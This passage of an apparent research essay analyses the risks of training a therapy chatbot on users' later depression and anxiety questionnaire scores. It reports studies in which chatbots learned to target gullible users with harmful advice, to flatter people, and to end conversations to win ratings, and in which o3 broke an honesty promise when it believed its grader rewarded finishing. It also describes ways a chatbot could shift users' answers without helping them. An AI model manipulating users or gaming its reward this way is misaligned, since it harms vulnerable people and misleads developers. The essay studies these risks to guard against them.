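A simpler rule is to count all silent users as unchanged, or all as failures. The table shows the average reward in the same example, where the true average is always 4 and "failure" means a 5-point rise in score.

| Treatment of silent users | 80% of both groups answer | Only 20% of the unimproved answer |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| Count them as unchanged | 3.2 | 3.2 |
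| Count them as failures | 2.2 | 0.7 |

Counting a missing later score as no change keeps the reward from rising when users whose scores haven't improved drop out. But the reward still rises when users who got worse drop out, and those are the people a developer most needs to hear from. For example, a user whose score goes from 16 to 20 contributes −4 if she answers and 0 if she doesn't.

Counting a missing score as a failure also removes that gain, unless someone deteriorates by more than 5 points. But it rewards the chatbot for getting users to complete forms. Getting one silent, unimproved user to answer would raise the reward by 5 points, as much as a meaningful improvement in someone else. The chatbot could learn to nag users, or to keep them in the app until the form is due, which brings back the reward for retention that later scores were supposed to replace. Wei and colleagues similarly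 object that penalties for missing data move the evaluation away from the outcome of interest.

#### Paying for answers

Paying people to answer works only if money persuades those whose silence is related to their symptoms, and if they then answer carefully. The only study in Pratap and colleagues' collection that paid participants had the longest retention, at 26 days. It was also one of the trials that Hamitouche and colleagues reanalysed, so payment didn't solve the problem. *Digital Mental Health Interventions for Young People Aged 16-25 Years*, a review, found average retention of 73% in studies with incentives and 65% in those without. The studies differed in other ways too, so incentives may not explain the 8-point gap.

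Someone who fills out the PHQ-9 only to get paid may give the same answer to all nine questions. Payment reduces the number of users who don't respond, but it doesn't change how the reward treats those who still don't, so the chatbot would still get a higher reward if users it failed to help stopped responding.

#### Contacting a random sample of leavers

The most reliable remedy is to pick some of the silent users at random and try hard to reach them. In the example, 10 of the 50 silent users improved by 8 points, so a random sample of them would average 1.6. The users who answered averaged 6.4, so the overall average is (50 × 6.4 + 50 × 1.6) ÷ 100 = 4. The developer doesn't need to know why anyone was silent. If the developer reached ten randomly chosen silent users, the overall average would typically be off by about half a point. Reaching a hundred, in a larger group of users, would reduce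 the error to about 0.16.

This assumes that nearly everyone in the sample responds. Suppose the developer calls ten people, two of whom improved, and reaches both of them but only two of the other eight. The four people reached then average 4 and the overall estimate is 5.2, which corrects only half of the bias. A chatbot could still gain by annoying people so much that they refuse the call, but it would have much less influence over a conversation with a researcher than over a form in its own app. People who delete a therapy app may want to be left alone, so the developer would need their permission at the start to call them later.

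### Users who leave because they are well

Ruth might also stop using the chatbot because she feels better and no longer needs it. If she then ignores the form, a rule that counts missing forms as failures would penalize the chatbot even though she improved.

It is unclear how common this is. In *Guided Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Adult Depression and Anxiety*, patients who didn't finish the programme still had moderate to large improvements, which suggests that some stopped because they were satisfied. *Outpatient Psychotherapy Improves Symptoms and Reduces Health Care Costs* found that patients who ended therapy early improved, but much less than those who finished. In *Patient outcomes and session dose in a randomized controlled trial*, a trial of a sleep treatment, meaningful improvement was unrelated to dropping out. All three relied on people who left treatment but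 still gave researchers their scores, and people who give none may be different.

If the users who improve most and those who get worse both drop out, the average can be right even though training goes wrong. Suppose 25 users improve by 12 points, 50 improve by 4 and 25 get worse by 4, for an average improvement of 4. If only the middle 50 answer the later questionnaires, the average is still 4, but training gets no scores for the conversations that helped most or for those that did harm.

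The developer can at least distinguish people who leave the app from people who leave the study by emailing or texting the form to everyone, including those who have deleted the app. The developer could also ask departing users whether they are leaving because they feel better, because the chatbot isn't helping, or for some other reason. It would be unwise to reward the chatbot when users say they feel better, because it could learn to tell people they have recovered and encourage them to leave, and users might agree out of politeness. Instead, a few weeks after users leave, the developer could call a random sample of those who said they felt better and give them the PHQ-9 to see how many have recovered.

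## Whether a model could learn to change the answers without improving the symptoms

Even if every user filled in the second form, they would do so after six weeks of talking to the chatbot. Ruth's score could fall from 16 to 10 because she sleeps better and no longer thinks she is a failure, in which case the chatbot may have helped her. It could also fall to 10 because she gives milder answers about the same symptoms, which would earn the same reward even though she is no better off.

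No study has shown a chatbot learning to change patients' answers without improving their symptoms when real PHQ-9 or GAD-7 scores were its reward. *TherapyGym* and the newer *PsychePass* (2026) both use simulated therapy instead. *PsychePass* has models counsel scripted clients, compares the models in a tournament and turns the results into a reward. Any estimate of the risk therefore depends on theory, research on self-report, and experiments with other kinds of feedback.

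### Ways to lower a score without helping

One way a chatbot could change Ruth's answers without improving her symptoms is by causing response shift, a change in how a person understands or uses a questionnaire's scale. The PHQ-9 asks how often a problem has bothered someone, so Ruth could be as tired as before but decide that being tired after work doesn't count. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* (Stone, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that response shift can happen without a chatbot. In one line of research, people who had already answered several anxiety questions set a higher standard for calling themselves anxious. An extreme experience, such as the pain of childbirth, can also raise the top of someone's scale, so they later rate the same level of pain lower. A chatbot could have a similar effect by repeatedly comparing Ruth's low mood with much worse depression.

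Users may also want to please the chatbot. If it tells Ruth how proud it is of her progress and that it can't wait to see her new score, she may feel that a high score would be ungrateful. Psychologists use the term "demand characteristics" for cues like these, which reveal what answer someone hopes for. It is hard to say how many points such cues could take off a PHQ-9 score. As Stone and colleagues point out, separating a change in feelings from a change in reporting requires an objective measure, which researchers rarely have for feelings. The team behind PowerED, the opioid programme, did suspect some under-reporting.

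Ruth has to remember two weeks when she fills in the form, so a cheerful conversation just beforehand might also make those weeks seem better than they were. A chatbot with access to the date could save its warmest messages for that evening. This would probably affect vague items, such as feeling down, more than items about appetite or sleep.

The chatbot could also discourage disclosure. If it changes the subject whenever Ruth mentions hopelessness, she may learn to keep such thoughts to herself and may then leave them off the form. This is the most dangerous possibility, because a false "not at all" to the question about death or self-harm could prevent someone from offering her help.

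### First scores that are too high

Raising the first score earns as much reward as lowering the later one by the same amount. First scores already tend to be too high. Researchers have long noticed that people report fewer symptoms when they answer the same questions again, but it was unclear whether their feelings had changed.

Shrout, Stadler and colleagues (2018) separated these possibilities in *Initial Elevation Bias in Subjective Reports* by randomly assigning people to start answering at different times. In one of four studies, law graduates reported their moods around a state bar exam. Most kept a diary from five weeks before the exam until a week after it, but a small group gave their first report a week after the exam, when the diary group had largely recovered. That morning, the first-time group reported anxiety 0.84 standard deviations higher than the diary group did, a large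 difference. Both groups had taken the same exam, so the most likely explanation is that first answers are exaggerated.

*Bias in Self-Reports* (Anvari, Efendic and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar experiment with the GAD-7 and the PHQ-8. One group filled in both forms twice, two weeks apart, and the other filled them in only on the second date. The analysis included 1,550 people.

| Average score on the second date | Answering for the first time | Answering for the second time | Difference |
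|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-8 | 9.17 | 8.47 | 0.70 |
| GAD-7 | 8.63 | 8.02 | 0.61 |

The paper reports that answers ran from 0 to 4 instead of the usual 0 to 3, so the differences might be a little smaller on the standard forms. The effect also doesn't appear in every study. Anvari and colleagues cite a diary study of more than 1,200 women that found no sign of it, and another of their own experiments found no clear effect on reports of negative feelings over the past month.

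If Ruth's first score was 0.7 points too high, her symptom change of 6 includes 0.7 points that no chatbot caused. This error doesn't reward one policy over another if everyone fills in the first form before talking to the chatbot. But many apps begin with an introductory chat, and if the form came after it, the model could earn more reward by getting new users to dwell on their worst days first. A developer can remove this incentive by putting the form first. Asking users to fill it in twice before they start, and counting only the second total, should also remove much of the initial exaggeration.

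### Rewards from a person who has changed

Most of these routes exist because the later score comes from someone the model has already influenced. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem mathematically.

Reinforcement learning theory usually describes a task as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of situations, or states (s), a set of actions (a), a rule for how actions lead from one state to the next, and a fixed function that assigns each step a reward. Carroll and colleagues replace the fixed reward function with one that depends on the person's "cognitive state", θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. They call the result a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process. The rule for what happens next becomes

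T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ),

the probability of the next situation and the next cognitive state, given the current ones and the system's action. One message can therefore change Ruth's life, how she judges her life, or both. Here s might include how much she sleeps and whom she sees, while θ includes what she counts as a bad night.

A developer then has to decide which version of Ruth should do the judging. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, and two of them are especially relevant to questionnaires:

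Final reward: maximise Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), judged throughout by the person at the end, θ_H.

Initial reward: maximise the same sum, judged throughout by the person at the start, θ₀.

Rewarding symptom change is closest to the final-reward objective, because Ruth in week six supplies the only part of the reward that the chatbot can affect once the first form is complete. The following made-up scores show how the two objectives can disagree about her:

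| What the chatbot does | Week-six score by Ruth's original standards | Week-six score by her standards at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Helps her sleep better and see friends | 12 | 12 |
| Persuades her that her symptoms are normal | 16 | 10 |

Ruth's starting score was 16. If her answers are judged by the standards she uses in week six, persuading her to rate the same symptoms lower earns 6 points and helping her earns 4, so training would favour persuasion. If they are judged by her original standards, persuasion earns nothing and help still earns 4.

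The initial-reward objective looks better in this example, but a developer can't ask the Ruth of six weeks ago to fill in a new form, and would have to train a model to predict her answers. Her original standards may also be part of the problem. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences a user called Charlie had when he started. If Charlie approved of his unhealthy ways of thinking then, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would have come to question them on his own. The paper calls this "reward lock-in". Similarly, if Ruth begins by believing that one mistake makes her a failure, she will still be a failure by that standard in week six, however much therapy has helped her.

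#### Why changing the time horizon isn't enough

An influence incentive is a reason, created by the reward, for a model to change the person who supplies the reward. In Carroll and colleagues' formal definition, one exists when every optimal policy makes the person's cognitive state develop differently than it would have without the system. This definition includes good influence, which is the purpose of therapy.

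A developer might try to prevent bad influence by having the model plan less far ahead. This works in one example, in which a recommender system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He rates the first at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he then rates each new one at +100. A system that maximizes only the next rating shows him none. If it maximizes the total over three or more steps, it converts him, because the later ratings outweigh the first.

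In their clickbait example, by contrast, a misleading headline earns a click today but makes the user trust the recommendations less tomorrow. A system that plans one step ahead always chooses clickbait, while one that plans further avoids it because the lost trust eventually reduces the reward.

Rewarding the chatbot for Ruth's scores six weeks later gives it time and an incentive to change what she counts as a symptom. Rewarding each session separately removes the incentive for such a slow plan, but brings back the incentive to flatter her into rating that session highly. It also keeps the model from learning slow methods that would really help. An expert's approval could replace Ruth's answers as the reward, as in MONA, but the expert can be misled too.

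After withdrawing a flattering update to GPT-4o in 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would, among other changes, give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should help with flattery that users come to regret, but not when the chatbot's influence also changes what they regret.

### Harmful advice for the users who reward it

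In the best-known experiment on this problem, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on immediate ratings from simulated users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* reports the experiment, which covered therapy, booking trips and events, advice about risky decisions, and political questions.

In the therapy setting, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote tens of thousands of user profiles. Each had a personal history, habits of thought and an opening message about one of twelve problems, including drinking, gambling, theft and violence. The chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, read each profile and wrote one reply. A second copy of that model played the user and rated the reply from 1 to 10. The team treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as having received a thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth a thumbs-down. They trained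 the chatbot on both groups, then repeated the process with the new version.

Some of the simulated users were "gameable", meaning that they gave high ratings to replies that supported a harmful wish, such as the wish to keep drinking. The others preferred sensible advice. When all the users were gameable, the chatbot learned within a few rounds to encourage these wishes, even though it had already had safety training and had behaved well in this setting at first.

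The team then made only 2% of users gameable. The chatbot learned to give them harmful advice while still advising the other 98% appropriately. It could identify the 2% from profiles that described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result held when the team removed those descriptions. Treating the two groups differently earns the most reward, because giving everyone sensible advice loses points with the 2% and encouraging everyone loses far more with the 98%.

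Such targeting is hard to detect from averages. On standard tests of flattery and toxic language, the chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as it had before training. When the team let a similar chatbot, trained with 10% gameable users, write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

Two remedies were only partly effective. The team first mixed conversations from safety training into each round. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the harmful advice in the therapy setting remained, although the chatbot did better on the standard tests. They also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove conversations it classified as harmful before each round of training. This often reduced the problem, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed the filter. In the booking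 setting, filtering stopped it from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it began to talk users out of booking instead.

#### How much this applies to questionnaires

Llama-3-8B-Instruct is small and old by late-2026 standards. Williams and colleagues found the same kind of behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters but are also far behind current systems. Each therapy conversation consisted of one message and one reply, and was rated immediately. The researchers also wrote the instructions that made some users reward bad advice, so the experiment shows that training can teach a model to find and exploit such users, but not how many real users are like them.

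The simulated users may also have been easier to influence than real ones. Sabour, NG and colleagues (2026) report in *PatientAct* that simulated therapy clients tend to accept a therapist's reinterpretations without resistance.

A later symptom score would discourage some of the behaviour in the experiment. Ruth might enjoy hearing tonight that she deserves a drink, but six weeks of heavy drinking would probably worsen her sleep and mood. The reward would then fall, much as it does for clickbait when the reward is measured over a longer period. But the chatbot could still target particular users. If a few users' questionnaire answers are easy to change, it could learn to recognise those users and treat them differently.

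The team's setting for risky decisions is slightly closer to a later questionnaire. Simulated users asked whether to do something harmful, such as stopping their medication, and then decided. Those who did it had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation higher. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks so that more users would go ahead. Carroll and colleagues' model would predict this, because the chatbot raised its later ratings by first changing what happened to the user. But the conversation lasted only two turns, and the team concedes that the link between harmful acts and good experiences was unrealistic.

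### Evidence from real users

Nobody seems to have directly replicated the therapy experiment, but two companies have since described what happened when they trained models on real users' reactions. Their results were milder and easier to notice.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, worked with the Meta AI chatbot, whose users mark about one message in a thousand with a heart. The team trained a reward model to predict hearts, then trained the chatbot with it, along with rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a randomised test on live users, the version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than a version trained without that reward.

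The chatbot had also learned to say goodbye more often, because users often give a heart at the end of a conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The share of such messages rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes ended conversations that users hadn't finished. Versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one example, a user says their day is going badly. The reply with the higher predicted chance of a heart still invites the user to talk, but it leaves out the closing question about what is on their mind and offers a list of resources. Training on hearts may have discouraged disclosure, though nobody designed the reward to do so.

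OpenAI had a more serious problem with an update to GPT-4o. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Before the launch, it had done well in automated tests, and users in a small trial had liked it. A few expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive results.

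A developer who trained on symptom change could make the same mistake more easily. If the chatbot had learned to change people's answers without improving their symptoms, the average PHQ-9 score would still fall, which is the result the developer had hoped for.

### Whether noise protects users

A late score gives so little information about any one message that training may fail to find good therapy, and manipulation should be hard to learn for the same reason. Williams and colleagues saw some evidence of this when they tried conversations of up to ten steps. Training became unstable, and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly compared with conversations of one or two steps. They expect this protection to disappear as methods for training over long conversations improve.

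Sparse feedback offers limited protection, since hearts on 0.1% of messages were enough to teach Meta's chatbot to say goodbye. But each heart was attached to a particular message, unlike a later PHQ-9 or GAD-7 score, and Han and colleagues had a million labelled examples. They warn that very long-term signals, such as whether users keep using the product, can be much harder to predict.

Noise also makes small effects harder to learn than large ones. Suppose a chatbot has one habit that lowers users' real symptoms by 0.3 points and another that lowers their answers by 1 point without changing their symptoms. It uses each habit with a random half of 1,000 users, and symptom change has a standard deviation of 6 points.

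| Habit | Chance that 1,000 users point training in the right direction | Users needed to detect the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers symptoms by 0.3 points | 79% | 12,500 |
| Lowers only the answers by 1 point | 99.6% | 1,100 |

The second column gives the chance that the estimated effect has the right sign, and the third uses the same thresholds as the earlier calculations. With a few thousand users, the developer could reliably reinforce the useless habit while still struggling to detect the helpful one. On average, training also pushes the model more than three times as hard towards a habit that earns 1 point as towards one that earns 0.3.

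These effect sizes are invented, and therapy could have the larger effect. But there is reason to worry that it won't, because helping Ruth with her sleep takes weeks and depends on her circumstances. A remark that makes people answer more mildly might work on many users, and it needs to work only once, shortly before they fill out the form.

However, training can reinforce only behavior the model already produces. A model with good safety training might use the manipulative habit with just 1% of users. Detecting the 1-point effect would then take about 28,500 users, more than twice as many as the helpful habit requires. Rare forms of good therapy would be equally hard to detect, but a developer can make them more common by first training the model on expert examples.

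Noise in the scores protects easily influenced users the least. If a habit lowers the scores of 2% of users by 5 points, the average effect is only 0.1 points, which would be almost impossible to detect. But if the model can recognise those users and tries the habit with half of them, the effect would be detectable with about 45 such users, or roughly 2,300 users in all.

Developers will also try to reduce noise in the reward, for example by predicting scores early or recruiting more users, which makes both therapy and manipulation easier for the model to learn. An exception is to let the model choose only each week's topic, with content approved by clinicians, because this leaves it few ways to manipulate users. It could still learn to schedule the most cheerful topic for the week when users fill out the questionnaire.

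### A model that already knows the questionnaire

All these calculations assume that the model learns by trial and error what raises the reward, but a language model may not need to. The PHQ-9 and its scoring rules are public, and a capable model can infer that a user who reports fewer bad days will score lower. If it also predicted that its reward depended on the score, it could try to influence users' answers from the start of training.

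Recent work shows that some models do act on such beliefs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models pursue what they think their grader, the automated process that scores their output, rewards. This is difficult to measure because a model that aims to help and a model that aims to get reward behave identically whenever the grader rewards helping.

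The team therefore trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In the first copy's documents, a grader rewarded one style of code and users preferred another. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then did the same programming tasks. If each used the style that its grader supposedly rewarded, its belief about the grader must have influenced the code. To check the method, the team applied it to models they had deliberately trained to please a particular party, and it correctly identified that party.

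The researchers then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised to be honest but could complete the work only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
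| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Further reinforcement learning widened the gap from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the model's honesty depended much more on what it predicted would be rewarded. Later versions also tended to follow the grader's preferences on programming style more often, though the strength of this trend varied between tasks.

This suggests that a therapy chatbot could learn to please a grader despite the noise. It could learn this in programming tasks, where feedback is fast and clear, and then do the same in conversations with Ruth. Højmark and colleagues did not test this. They measured versions without safety training, mostly on code, and they caution that the same model may seek reward in one kind of task and not in another. Knowing about the PHQ-9 could also lead to good behaviour. A chatbot trying to lower Ruth's score might help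 her sleep, since sleep is one of the items on the form.

### When changing someone's judgement is therapy

Therapy aims to produce some changes in how people answer. In cognitive therapy, a therapist might ask Ruth what evidence she has that cancelling dinner makes her a terrible friend. If she comes to judge herself less harshly, that is a real improvement, because the harsh judgement was the symptom. Her answer to the question about feeling bad about herself will then fall from 3 to 2, although she has cancelled just as many dinners.

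Tiredness is different, because if the chatbot persuades Ruth that everyone is exhausted and that she shouldn't count it, her score falls though she is just as tired. But this can be hard to distinguish from real improvement. The form asks about being bothered, and someone who learns to worry less about a bad night may be less bothered by it.

Carroll and colleagues propose a strict standard for acceptable influence, which they call unambiguous desirability. A policy meets it only if every version of the person the system could bring about would consider the policy at least as good as having no system. The standard rules out turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because the original Bob objects. But in several of their examples, the only policy that passes is to do nothing. The standard could also rule out good therapy, because Ruth at her lowest might insist that nobody try to make her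 feel better.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separately measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how much people's beliefs and behaviour change, in experiments on public policy, finance and health. A questionnaire score captures only part of that change. To tell therapy from manipulation, a developer also has to examine how the chatbot produced the change.

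A practical test could combine three questions. Would Ruth have agreed to this kind of change at the start? Would the chatbot have done the same if its reward didn't depend on a questionnaire? Would her answers stay the same once she knew what the chatbot had done?

The developer can ask the user the first question when she signs up. She might welcome help with judging herself less harshly but not with "learning to ignore tiredness". To answer the second, the developer could use Højmark and colleagues' method and create two copies of the chatbot, one that believes the PHQ-9 determines its reward and one that believes something else does, such as time spent with friends. If the first copy becomes much more cheerful in the days before the form is due, it is optimizing for her answers on the form.

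Answering the third question requires an experiment. Shortly before the second form, the developer would show a random half of users a plain account of the methods the chatbot had used with them. If Ruth has learned to question her harshest thoughts, reading about the methods shouldn't make those thoughts return. If informed users scored 2 points higher on average than the rest, part of the apparent improvement probably depended on users not knowing about the methods. About 140 users in each group would be enough to detect that difference. Reading the account could itself annoy people or suggest an answer, so the result would need careful interpretation.

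These are the answers one might expect for four kinds of behaviour:

| What the chatbot does | Would Ruth have agreed at the start? | Same behaviour without the form? | Same answers once she knows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps her question the belief that she is a failure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tells her that tiredness doesn't count | Probably not | Perhaps not | Probably not |
| Saves cheerful topics for the day of the form | No | No | Perhaps not |
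| Convinces her that she needs no friends except the chatbot | No | Perhaps | Perhaps |

The last case is the hardest to catch. By week six, Ruth might sincerely defend her new way of life, just as Bob defends his conspiracy theories, and she might give the same answers even after reading how the chatbot had encouraged it. The only evidence against this new life would be what she said at the start, so the developer would have to treat that as a reason to investigate, even when her score has fallen and she says she is happy.

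## What a lower score can miss, and how to check it

Suppose Ruth's fall from 16 to 10 is genuine. She sleeps better, feels less worthless and answers the questionnaire by the same standards as before. Even if a developer could be sure that every user's fall was genuine, lower totals might not be the right goal, because a total can fall while something important gets worse.

### Two users with the same total

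Tom, another user, also goes from 16 to 10 in six weeks:

| Problem | Ruth, later form | Tom, first form | Tom, later form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little interest or pleasure | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Feeling down | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Sleep | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Tiredness | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Appetite | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Feeling bad about oneself | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Concentration | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Slowed down or restless | 0 | 0 | 0 |
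| Thoughts of death or self-harm | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 16 | 10 |

Tom sleeps, eats and concentrates better, but he feels as low as before and now thinks about death or self-harm on more than half the days. His symptom change is 6, so training would reinforce the messages he received as strongly as those Ruth received.

The last PHQ-9 question, about thoughts of death or self-harm, deserves separate treatment. *A Bayesian network analysis of psychosocial risk and protective factors* describes it as a robust predictor of suicide attempts and deaths at any age, and *Suicidal ideation among mental health patients at hospital discharge* notes that it may signal risk even when depression has eased. A developer could add a large penalty whenever the answer rises, but that would increase the chatbot's incentive to discourage users from admitting these thoughts. Dropping the question from the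 reward removes that incentive, but makes Tom's improvement look even bigger, at 8 points. It would be safer to alert a person who can help Tom, and to keep his conversations out of training until a clinician has read them.

Tom is invented, but depression symptoms do vary this much. *Problematic assumptions have slowed down depression research* cites a study of 3,703 patients diagnosed with depression that found 1,030 different combinations of symptoms, the most common of which described only 1.8% of patients. Fried and Nesse (2015), in *Depression sum-scores don't add up*, argue that researchers should therefore analyse specific symptoms. Answers to single questions would make a noisy training reward, since each has only four possible values. Comparing these answers across large groups of users is more practical, and would show whether a new version of the chatbot improves sleep while leaving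 mood unchanged.

Some problems don't appear on the form. In 2020 two large research funders announced that the depression and anxiety studies they paid for would have to use the PHQ-9 and GAD-7. Patalay and Fried objected in *Prescribing measures* that common depression scales cover more than 50 different symptoms between them, and that the PHQ-9 leaves out anger, which often accompanies depression and is associated with worse outcomes. If every study used the same scale, a treatment could look effective because the scale missed the problems the treatment made worse. Rewarding a chatbot for lower scores on one scale carries the same risk, with the added danger that training will keep reinforcing whatever lowers those scores.

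### Clinicians' ratings and daily life

Patients know whether they have had therapy, but their questionnaires did not overstate its benefits compared with clinicians' ratings. Miguel, Harrer and colleagues (2025) combined 91 randomised trials that had used both measures in *Self-reports vs clinician ratings of efficacies of psychotherapies for depression*. Therapy reduced depression by 0.75 standard deviations more than the control condition on patients' questionnaires and by 0.87 on clinicians' ratings. The two measures gave the same result in trials with general adult populations.

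This is good evidence for using questionnaires to compare groups. But nobody in those trials was training a therapist to lower the score, and two measures can agree on average while disagreeing about individuals. In *Associations between commonly used patient-reported outcome tools in postpartum depression clinical practice*, 93 patients had PHQ-9 scores low enough to count as remission after 30 days. For 24 of them, about a quarter, clinicians' ratings were too high to count as remission.

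Changes in PHQ-9 score, which the reward would use, may agree less well with another scale than the scores themselves do. *Assessment of health-related quality of life in individuals with depressive symptoms* compared PHQ-9 changes with those on another self-report scale. The PHQ-9 change would distinguish a person who had improved on the other scale from one who hadn't changed 63% of the time. For a person who had deteriorated, this fell to 53%, where guessing would give 50%. Measurement error in both scales explains some of this, but a reward that hardly reflects deterioration would do little to discourage it.

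Daily functioning can also recover more slowly than symptoms. In *Functional outcomes with esketamine in treatment-resistant depression*, a study of a drug treatment, 46.7% of patients had reached remission of symptoms after six months, but only 33.3% had reached remission on a disability scale. The gap depends on the cut-off, and a looser one raised the second figure to 45%. *One-year follow-up of functional impairment in inpatients with mood and anxiety disorders* had more encouraging results, with its 94 patients in remission having, on average, only small problems left, mainly with judgement, flexibility and intimate relationships.

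Lower symptom scores therefore usually come with a better life, but Ruth could score 4 and still be unable to return to work. Patients seem to care about more than their symptoms. *Broader conceptualization of remission assessed by the remission from depression questionnaire* cites research in which daily functioning and quality of life each helped predict whether patients considered themselves in remission, even after accounting for symptoms.

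### Feeling better while depending on the chatbot

Neither questionnaire covers whom Ruth sees or whether she could manage without the app. Suppose she stops accepting dinner invitations and talks to the chatbot instead. She no longer spends the afternoon dreading the evening, so her GAD-7 score falls. The harm may appear only months later, when her friends have stopped inviting her.

A randomised experiment suggests that attachment to a chatbot can grow without any change in symptoms. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* studied 2,028 UK adults. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it warmer and more personal, or more distant. After four weeks, people with the warmer versions reported more sadness when conversations ended and a stronger intention to seek AI companionship, each by 6 points on a 100-point scale.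 Their emotional health, measured partly with a short depression and anxiety questionnaire, was no different.

A reward based only on symptoms would have scored these versions equally. If the developer also gave some weight to session ratings, the reward could favour the warmer versions, because users found them 7 points more engaging. The experiment used a general-purpose model and members of the public, so the effects on people with depression could be larger or smaller.

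In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. On average, they became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less with other people. A developer who measured only how users felt would have missed the drop in socialising. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes. People who used ChatGPT more ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, but they chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to the heavier use.

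*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion app Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, people who used the app more intensively tended to spend less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others tended to have lower well-being. The associations were small. The survey measured app use, time with others and well-being at the same time, so it can't show which came first. Unhappy people may have withdrawn from others and turned to the app.

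Companionship from a chatbot can also help. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes research in which an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as a human stranger did. In another study, however, daily texting with a human peer worked better. A chatbot may be a clear improvement for someone with nobody to talk to, but the danger is greater for someone like Ruth, who still has friends she could lose.

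### Checks to keep out of training

#### The same form from an independent body

A university or health service could send users the PHQ-9 and keep their individual answers from the company. Ruth would then have less reason to please the chatbot, and the chatbot couldn't time a cheerful conversation to come just before a form it didn't know about. *Deterioration in mental health* points out that patients sometimes use questionnaires to make sure they get the services they want. If the independent body had no say over her care, Ruth wouldn't have that reason to exaggerate.

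The developer could randomly assign users to receive the form from the company or from the independent body. If scores averaged 10 on the company's form and 11.2 on the independent body's, about 1.2 points of the apparent improvement would depend on who sent the form. Detecting a difference that size takes about 390 users in each group. This is the cheapest check, but if the chatbot has persuaded Ruth that tiredness doesn't count, she will leave it out whoever sends the form, and the check will miss it.

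#### Letting a chatbot ask the questions

Some developers may prefer that a chatbot give the questionnaire, and one study appears to support this. *Development and Evaluation of HopeBot* (2025) tested a voice chatbot, built on GPT-4o, that talks with a user for up to 20 turns and then asks the nine PHQ-9 questions. The analysis covered 132 adults in the UK and China, who completed the form first alone and then with HopeBot.

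The two sets of scores had an agreement of 0.91, where 1 is perfect. They were identical for 45% of participants and differed by an average of 1.3 points, with no tendency for HopeBot's to be higher or lower. Even so, 28% of people had scores in two different severity bands. Everyone filled in the form alone first, so memory of their answers may have increased the agreement. The team had also excluded 59 of the 191 people who enrolled, for incomplete or poor-quality responses.

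The result suggests that just being questioned by a chatbot doesn't change people's answers much. It is weak evidence about a chatbot rewarded for low scores, because HopeBot wasn't rewarded for them and talked to each person only once. A third of participants asked HopeBot to explain a question or the scoring. A chatbot trained to reduce scores could respond by suggesting that a bad night "doesn't really count".

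High agreement wouldn't rule this out. The study measured agreement with ICC(3,1), which ignores a constant difference between two sets of scores. If a chatbot lowered everyone's score by exactly 3 points, the ICC would stay the same. HopeBot's average difference of 0.05 points rules out such a shift in that study, but a developer who monitored only the ICC could miss one. And if six weeks of conversation had changed what Ruth counts as a symptom, she would give the same low answers alone and to the chatbot, so the two scores would agree perfectly but both be misleading.

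#### Interviews by assessors who don't know the version

A trained interviewer can ask what time Ruth woke up, when she last saw a friend and what she did yesterday. Those answers are harder to influence than her judgement of how often tiredness has bothered her. The interviewer shouldn't know which version of the app she used. In the trials that Miguel and colleagues analysed, clinicians' ratings showed a larger benefit from therapy than patients' ratings did. The difference was 0.20 standard deviations when clinicians might have known who had received therapy, and 0.10 when they didn't. The margins of error overlap, but bias would produce a difference in this direction. Concealing the treatment from interviewers is easier with two versions of an app than with most psychotherapy, because users needn't know which version they have either.

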